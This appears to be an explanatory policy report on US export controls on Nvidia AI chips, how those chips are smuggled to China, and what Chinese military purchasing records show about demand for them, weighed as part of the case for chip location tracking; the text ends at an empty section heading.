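# Military and cyber uses of AI chips diverted to China, and the case for tracking chips

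## Which chips are restricted, and what is the national security claim?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, including the A100, the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell series. Since 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a government licence before sending the most powerful chips to China, mainly to keep them from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and from its intelligence and security services. Some chips still reach China, either under licence or through smugglers, and Chinese companies rent many more in data centres abroad. Members of Congress therefore want chips to include a way to check their location after sale. It is hard to establish whether this would weaken China's military or its hackers, because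 a military unit may never have received the chips it requested, and any it did receive may have been imported legally or made little difference.

### What an AI chip does

An ordinary central processor has a few dozen powerful cores, each able to work through a long and varied list of instructions. An accelerator has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. This design suits neural networks, the software behind modern AI. A network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. To process a sentence, the computer turns the words into numbers and multiplies them by one table after another. The millions of multiplications within a table don't depend on one another, so an accelerator can do thousands at a time.

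A chip's performance depends on how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it fetches the weights from memory and, when a job is spread over many chips, how fast the chips pass results to each other. American regulators have used each of these speeds at one time or another to decide which chips to restrict, and Nvidia has designed chips for China to meet whichever limits were in force.

Training creates an AI model. The computer repeatedly runs enormous amounts of text or images through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Training a leading language model occupies thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes far fewer. A single server with eight H200s can run a large open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with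 suitable hardware can use it. A military laboratory that wants to run a Chinese company's published model therefore needs only a server or two. A handful of smuggled chips could be enough for that, though they would be almost no help to the company in training the model.

Weapons simulations and hacking tools can use the same kind of arithmetic as chatbots. To simulate a hypersonic missile, engineers divide the air around it into millions of small cells and repeatedly solve the same equations in every cell. In *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS points out that the parallel design that suits AI also suits modelling missiles and nuclear weapons. The match is imperfect, because such simulations often need more digits of precision than AI does, and chips vary in how much high-precision arithmetic they offer.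 A language model that searches software for flaws, or drafts code to exploit them, uses the chip just as a chatbot does. An exporter with an order for H100s cannot tell from the hardware which of these uses the buyer intends.

### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The first restriction came on 26 August 2022, when the US government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would be diverted to a "military end use" or "military end user", according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022).

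A general rule followed on 7 October, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule's chip provisions took effect on 21 October and covered any chip above certain levels of performance and link speed. Most applications faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse them unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise.

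Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near-copies of the A100 and H100 whose slower links kept them below the restricted level. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that link speed would no longer count, and that a chip would need a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and the RTX 4090 gaming card.

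The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release gave 16 November 2023 as the start date for the restrictions, but the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gives 17 November. Neither date mattered much for Nvidia, because the government told the company on 23 October that the restrictions applied immediately, as Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported.

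Under the 2023 rule, exporters also need a licence to sell controlled chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS confirmed this again on 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). Exporters had become unsure about the requirement after the Trump administration abandoned a later, broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

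Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fast memory but only a fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed. Nvidia could sell it without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the change, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. The government licensed some H20 sales that August, but Nvidia took in only about $60 million under those licences.

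On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirms that date. The new policy took effect on 15 January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge applications case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) score below 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H200 scores about 16,000. Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips score well above the TPP ceiling, and BIS still presumes that it will deny applications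 to export them.

The conditions, as written, are fairly demanding. An exporter must certify that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and that the sale does not violate the bans on military users and uses. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over a network.

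The number of licences that followed became public only on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship to Chinese buyers, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000, which together make up about 31 per cent of the approved total. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that it alleges have military backing, but their listing does not establish that any of these chips would go to a military user.

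The US has approved the sale of many chips to China, but as far as anyone has shown, very few have been delivered. MLex (2026) reported that in May 2026 Beijing had still not formally approved imports of the H200, although more than ten Chinese companies had been cleared to buy it. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that no H200s had arrived by that month, and that in July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

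### Five sources of American compute in China

Chinese organisations get American-designed compute (computing capacity) in five ways, including licensed sales and smuggling, and it is easy to mistake chips obtained in other ways for smuggled ones.

Many of the restricted chips in China were bought before they were banned. Chinese buyers could purchase the A100 until the summer of 2022, the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and the H20 until April 2025, so an A800 in a Chinese military laboratory today could have entered the country legally. When companies asked for longer notice of new controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in the 2023 rule that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

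Smuggled chips are those that someone deliberately moves into China without the required licence, typically through a third country. American prosecutors have brought several cases, one over servers worth billions of dollars.

Resale inside China is harder to detect, whether or not the chip entered the country lawfully. Since October 2022, transferring a controlled chip within China has required a licence, just as exporting one does, and the 2026 policy keeps the presumption of denial for such transfers. The requirement is hard to enforce because American inspectors need the host government's cooperation to check on a buyer. CSIS's Allen writes that even before the 2022 rules, when American firms complied with a ban on sales to Chinese military users, reseller networks inside China supplied the military anyway.

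With remote access, a Chinese company rents computing in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and sends its work over the network, so no chip enters China. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025) that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. BIS had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

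That changed on 19 November 2026 with a new rule that requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that the threshold equals the full power of about 750 H100s or H200s. The requirement does not cover smaller rentals. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule as well, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced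 Computing* (2026).

### The military, and why the rules cover the whole country

The PLA comprises China's army, navy, air force and missile force, along with newer branches that include a Cyberspace Force for operations on computer networks. It buys from ordinary companies as well as state arms makers. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China draws on civilian industry and research for defence. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) study PLA purchasing notices. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they report seeing requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms, all of them commercial products.

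BIS argued in 2022 that if the policy blurs the line between technology companies and military suppliers, a seller who promises to avoid military customers cannot be sure of keeping that promise. Allen gives this as the reason the chip controls apply to all of China and not only to known military organisations.

In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asserted that China was already using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. It also cited calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of citizens. A year later, the bureau added that Chinese developers could train AI models on the chips and that those models could then help to design or operate weapons. This indirect use requires different evidence from direct military use,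 because the chips may never leave a civilian data centre.

American experience lends some support to the general idea that militaries need advanced chips. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began bringing AI into military use in 2017, found the department's existing computers unsuited to the work and had to build its own infrastructure. CSIS's Allen writes that a significant share of the project's budget, which rose to more than $250 million a year, went on computing. So at least one large military has wanted these chips badly, though this doesn't show how much China's military gains from them.

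### Four claims behind the case for tracking

The case for tracking chips on military grounds is narrower than the case for controlling them. It rests on four claims:

1. Smugglers and other intermediaries divert restricted chips to China in large numbers.
2. Chinese military or cyber units benefit from the diverted chips, either by using them directly or by using AI models that Chinese companies trained on them.
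3. The benefit exceeds what those units would get from other compute, such as Chinese-made chips, old stock, licensed imports or rented capacity.
4. Tracking would prevent a useful share of that benefit.

All four claims have to hold. If smuggling is large but the PLA could do the same work on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, tracking might protect an American commercial lead without reducing a military threat. If the benefit is real but comes mostly through rented data centres, a device that reports a chip's location would show that the chip is where its licence allows. The third claim also links tracking to the dispute over licences, because each H200 that China receives legally reduces the difference that a smuggled one can make.

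The most prominent advocate in Congress is Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. When his committee approved a tracking bill in March 2026, he argued that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they will not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). McFaul and Bresnick conclude that more American compute will probably strengthen China's military AI, but they concede that public purchasing notices do not let them judge how much American hardware the PLA uses. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

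Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disputes the second and third claims. He has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons, and that China does not need them to build its military. He also argues that bans strengthen Chinese chipmakers by sheltering them from competition. The administration defends its H200 policy partly on similar grounds. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement, Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

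The sides are closer on tracking itself than these disputes suggest. Nvidia announced in December 2026 that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location and identity, The Korea Times reported.

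## How do restricted chips reach China, and how many?

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He spoke of "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). So Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. The scale is much harder to establish, because investigators can count only the shipments they find out about.

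### One route, step by step

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that will run them, but others change hands several times. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo install the chips, usually eight to a machine, and sell the servers to data centres or distributors. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a few large distributors then supply a much looser network of small resellers around the world. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but can see very little of what happens after that, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. He placed the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges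 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Smugglers usually get involved near the end of this chain. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip controls at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment can contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. Until November 2026, American exporters generally needed no government licence to sell to a buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

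American prosecutors describe one version of this route in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They accuse three men connected with Super Micro. One has since pleaded guilty, but the account as a whole is still an allegation. In the prosecutors' account, two Super Micro insiders worked with brokers who had customers in China. The insiders told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the court papers, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

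From the purchase order onward, every genuine invoice and delivery note names Company-1 instead of the true buyer, so anyone further up the chain who checks the paperwork will find it consistent. In this case, some people at the seller allegedly knew where the servers were going and hid it from their own compliance department with false documents that showed Company-1 as the end user.

Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a distributor or reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. However, Avellar and Grunewald explain that under BIS guidance, a warning sign in a transaction obliges the seller to ask questions, and a seller can't escape liability by avoiding the information. A foreign reseller is liable under American law wherever it is, because the controls apply to the goods wherever they go. BIS can fine such a reseller on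 its own authority, but the Justice Department can't imprison anyone until they are in custody, and investigators usually need a foreign government's help to see a company's records there. In practice, the firms that American courts can easily reach can claim they didn't know about the diversion, and a shell company in Malaysia may no longer exist when investigators look for it.

### The criminal cases

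Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Houston made public on 8 December 2025, was the first AI chip smuggling case to end in a conviction. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

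The shell company in this case, Hao Global in Texas, had done no business for ten years and operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect his first purchase, worth $10.8 million. He then filed papers that described the chips as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and then went to Hong Kong. Prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China, roughly a third of the $160 million in the headlines. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

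Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation. They allege that Fanyue Gong had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with ones naming an invented company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly recruited inspectors for the mislabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. When the Justice Department announced the case, both men were in custody awaiting further proceedings and, unlike Hsu, had not admitted anything.

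The Super Micro case is much larger. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and reports often give that as the amount smuggled. The Justice Department gives a firm figure for only part of it, at least $510 million of servers diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total that reached China is presumably between the two figures.

The defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas that stood in for machines already in China. They showed some to Super Micro's auditors in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Counting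 boxes and reading serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors switch the machines on.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder who sat on its board when prosecutors charged him, pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was postponed to March 2027, according to MLex's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, and an inquiry led by its board found no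 evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers to Chinese customers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 1,000 Blackwell chips. The prosecutors called one of the nine, a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, the "central figure". Others worked for Super Micro. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The charges in this case are also unproven.

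Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, could turn out to be a bigger case than any of these, but prosecutors have not charged it. The company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That figure covers all the Nvidia hardware the group imported, and a cloud company has an obvious lawful use for chips. American investigators want to know how many of the chips went on to China.

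They opened their inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Huang testified that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. At one site in Malaysia, it would not let Nvidia's staff open certain boxes. He said Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling but is still looking. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its servers, and whether the ones it sent to Malaysia then went elsewhere. Singaporean authorities questioned a former executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, but did not find enough evidence to charge her, The Korea Times reported. China calls the spying accusation groundless.

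On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a special licence, usually refused, to receive American goods. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with the controls, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. One of the six, an Alibaba subsidiary, helped to finance Megaspeed. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. To list a company, officials need only judge that there is a significant risk of diversion, which is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

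Several smaller cases follow the same pattern. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described a California firm accused of sending at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, and a Florida property company accused of exporting chips through Malaysia and Thailand. In a March 2026 case, prosecutors accused three people of trying to order 750 servers, worth $170 million, through front companies in Thailand. Because that charge concerns an attempt, it doesn't add to the count of chips in China.

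### How many chips

The best-known estimate, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. People tend to quote the median without the range, but at the low end of the range the true figure could be less than a tenth of the median.

CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known smuggling cases. Such a model gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, then combines values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The median is the middle of that spread. The most important unknown is the share of smuggling that goes undetected. If investigators catch half of all smuggling, the total is twice what they know about, but if they catch a twentieth,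 it is twenty times as much. Nobody can observe that share directly, so the result depends heavily on the judgement of whoever sets its range.

CNAS also estimated how much of the AI computing capacity that China acquired in 2024 came from smuggled chips. For training AI models, they made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the new capacity, with a median of 10 per cent. For inference, they made up between 1 and 30 per cent, with a median of 6 per cent.

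A newer estimate is considerably higher. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is a unit of arithmetic speed, so a Blackwell chip counts as two or more and an older or weaker chip as a fraction of one. The CNAS and Epoch figures are not directly comparable, because CNAS counted chips in a single year and Epoch added up computing power over several.

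Epoch's estimate is better supported than the CNAS model because it includes a tally of evidence from indictments and investigative journalism. That tally alone comes to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, almost exactly the bottom of Epoch's range. The low end therefore implies that hardly any smuggling has gone undetected, which seems unlikely. But many of the entries are allegations that no court has tested, and a missing chip may not be in China. If one of the big cases proved unfounded, the low end would fall.

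Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because an exporter evading American controls has more reason to misdescribe the goods to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs, which doesn't enforce those controls. But countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons, such as goods in transit, so the gap at most suggests smuggling.

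The 750 servers in the Thai case were priced at about $227,000 each, or around $28,000 a chip if each held eight chips. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 110,000 chips, though it would buy fewer if the servers held more expensive Blackwell chips. Even so, if smuggling explains most of the gap, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low.

Singapore once accounted for 28 per cent of Nvidia's sales revenue but only 1 per cent of its deliveries, which aroused suspicion in Washington. The gap need not indicate smuggling. Many companies have their bills sent to offices in Singapore and their servers delivered elsewhere, as Tom's Hardware's *Singapore AI chip court case adjourned until August* points out.

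### The share of China's compute

Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total compute. Known cases account for nearly 300,000, which Epoch says is about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. That implies around 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production, so the smuggled share of the total would be about a fifth at the bottom of Epoch's range and more than half at the top.

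The share shrinks to about a quarter if Epoch's median is compared with a total that includes rented computing. Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated that total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds. A colleague instead estimated how much computing China's AI companies need for their work and reached 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

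These comparisons all rate chips by peak arithmetic speed and ignore the speed of memory and of the links between chips. They may also count many chips that sit idle or lack the software to run together. Still, unless Epoch is badly wrong, smuggling is one of China's main sources of AI computing, and the first of the four claims behind tracking looks sound. The estimates cover the whole country, though, and nobody has published a comparable one for the PLA.

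### Nvidia's account

Huang's admission in December 2026 reversed his earlier position. In Taiwan in 2025, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer reported. He also told lawmakers that year that Nvidia's customers knew diversion was illegal and so "monitor themselves very carefully". Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren later called such statements "materially false or misleading", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Nvidia replied that strict compliance is a top priority and that it gives no service or support to diverted systems.

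There was already evidence of diversion when Huang claimed there was "no evidence". In February 2025, Singapore's police had raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three over the diversion of Nvidia-powered servers. Huang has since testified that he learned of the federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". An investigation isn't proof, and he may have meant that nobody had shown him proof.

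The chips in known diversion cases alone provide about a quarter as much computing as China's legal and domestic supply. For the security argument, this is a better comparison than the diverted chips' share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, which Nvidia could still argue is small because it ships millions of AI chips a year.

Nvidia's current position is narrower than its earlier denial. In written testimony, Huang said that to his knowledge Nvidia had made no sales of restricted chips to buyers that it thought might pass them on illegally, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. This closely follows the legal test, under which a seller is liable for a reseller's conduct if it knew or ignored the signs. Huang's statement could be true even if hundreds of thousands of chips were diverted. Warren told the hearing that Huang had lied when he said he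 had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, because some were reportedly turning up at a data-centre project in Shanghai, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The Justice Department's investigation may settle who is right.

### Who ends up with the chips

The prosecutions have produced plenty of evidence about smuggling methods, such as the use of shell companies and hair dryers, but very little about who uses the chips. When prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, the US Attorney said that chips like his could help to design weapons, operate drones and analyse intelligence. But prosecutors would not speculate on how these particular chips were being used, or on whether a foreign government was involved, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). To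 convict a smuggler, they need to show that he knowingly exported the goods without a licence, but not who ended up using them.

Most of the named users are commercial. The Super Micro servers reportedly went to Alibaba through a company in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, but Alibaba denies receiving them. Press reports linked the Singapore arrests to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, but the three men are charged with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where the servers would go. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek holds banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. No PLA unit or state hacking group has been publicly identified as the recipient in any of the main cases, so most of the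 evidence about military buyers comes from purchasing notices.

One named user has a possible military connection. CNBC reported in December 2026 that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang used 16 Nvidia A800s to train an AI model that analyses images. CNBC also linked the company's satellite technology to Iranian surveillance of American military bases. Nvidia told CNBC that it had not sold the A800 since 2023, according to Hürriyet Daily News. It is unclear when Chang Guang bought the chips, so they may be old stock that was sold legally.

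## What do Chinese military purchasing records show?

Chinese purchasing notices usually identify the buyer, sometimes down to the military unit, whereas the smuggling cases identify sellers and routes but almost never the final user. The notices seldom show how a chip got into the country.

The PLA posts many of its purchases online so that companies will compete to supply them. For a single purchase, the buyer may announce the planned purchase, then publish a tender inviting bids, and finally publish an award notice with the winning supplier and the price. The public record usually ends there. The supplier still has to find and deliver the chips, and the buyer still has to use them, but neither has much reason to disclose this.

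A chip's appearance in a purchasing notice can mean anything from a wish to a signed contract. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown's CSET studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They counted notices of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders as requests, and they warn that a request does not show whether any proposal led to a working system that the PLA adopted. Their collection leaves out classified purchases, and the notices have since gone offline, so other researchers can't easily check them.

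### WireScreen's count

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) is the fullest public study of the PLA's chip purchases. It was published on 1 June 2026 by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. John Costello, who used to work in the White House's cyber office, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The records run from 2019 to 2025, and more than 540 of them name a specific accelerator, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

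| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | When Nvidia could generally sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Until August 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Hardly ever, because the licence requirement came before volume shipments |
| H800 | 17 | Until October 2023 |

These are counts of records, not chips. A single record can cover a cluster with hundreds of servers or an order for four workstations. The four models account for 322 of the records that list a chip, and the remaining 220 or so list other models.

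The totals alone overstate how much of the demand was for banned chips, because some of the chips were legal to sell for a time. The A100 came out in 2020, and a buyer could have requested one lawfully for about the first two years. WireScreen places the 70 A800 records within the roughly one-year period when Nvidia could sell that chip to most Chinese customers. The study's main finding is still that the A100, H100 and H800 all kept appearing in the records after the United States restricted them.

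WireScreen found purchasing records from across the PLA, including the air force, the missile force, the space and cyberspace branches, and the Joint Logistics Support Force. It also found records from the equipment-development arm of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Cyberspace Force bought or sought more American AI technology than any other branch, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Some of the units simulate nuclear explosions or plan war games, and one cyber unit wanted servers that could run password-cracking software. The records also include two blacklisted institutions: the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which has developed supercomputers for the military, and the National University of Defense Technology.

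WireScreen traced 374 companies that supplied these buyers or bid to do so. Some are large listed firms that have operated for decades. Others have a single employee and seem to exist only to bid for one blacklisted customer. One pattern was a company switching from food trading to GPU distribution on the same day it changed its name. Another was a sudden increase in registered capital, in one case 64-fold, which would make a tiny company look substantial enough to bid.

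Costello reports that military buyers also often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, two Chinese brands that the PLA approves. On paper, these orders look like purchases of Chinese technology, which China encourages its military to buy. The count of 540 could therefore be too low, since a search for Nvidia's chips would miss notices that give only the server's brand.

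### Requests

The weakest evidence comes from notices that only announce a plan to buy. Burgiss (2025), in *China’s Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, found two of these from the Central Military Commission's logistics department. The first, from July 2024, was for servers with four H100s, and the second, from January 2025, was for a server with eight. The second notice required "genuine licensed products", which is strange because a military customer had practically no chance of getting a licence. Burgiss, who works for the data company Exovera, presents both notices as part of a pattern of Chinese buyers obtaining restricted chips, but the department had no supplier when it published them.

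CSET's researchers found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026. McFaul and Bresnick describe one from May 2025, in which a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, enough to fill two servers. The laboratory wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using published language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Such modelling can show how visible an object is to radar and heat sensors. It is unclear from the request whether the laboratory found a supplier.

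Two other requests in the same collection are harder to interpret. One, from July 2025, was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could serve many purposes, including weapons modelling. By then Nvidia had needed a licence to sell the H20 for only three months, so a dealer could easily have had some left over from the billions of dollars' worth that Nvidia had sold lawfully.

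The other request, from July 2024, was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick treat this as an attempt to reach controlled hardware through an intermediary. But the V100 is an older chip that falls below the American thresholds, so a supplier with no A100s could have qualified. Ten million core-hours is also fairly modest, about what eighteen 64-core processors would provide in a year.

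Many notices in the CSET collection require Chinese technology rather than Nvidia hardware. A count of requests for Nvidia hardware leaves out these notices, so it would not show how heavily the PLA depends on American chips.

### Awards

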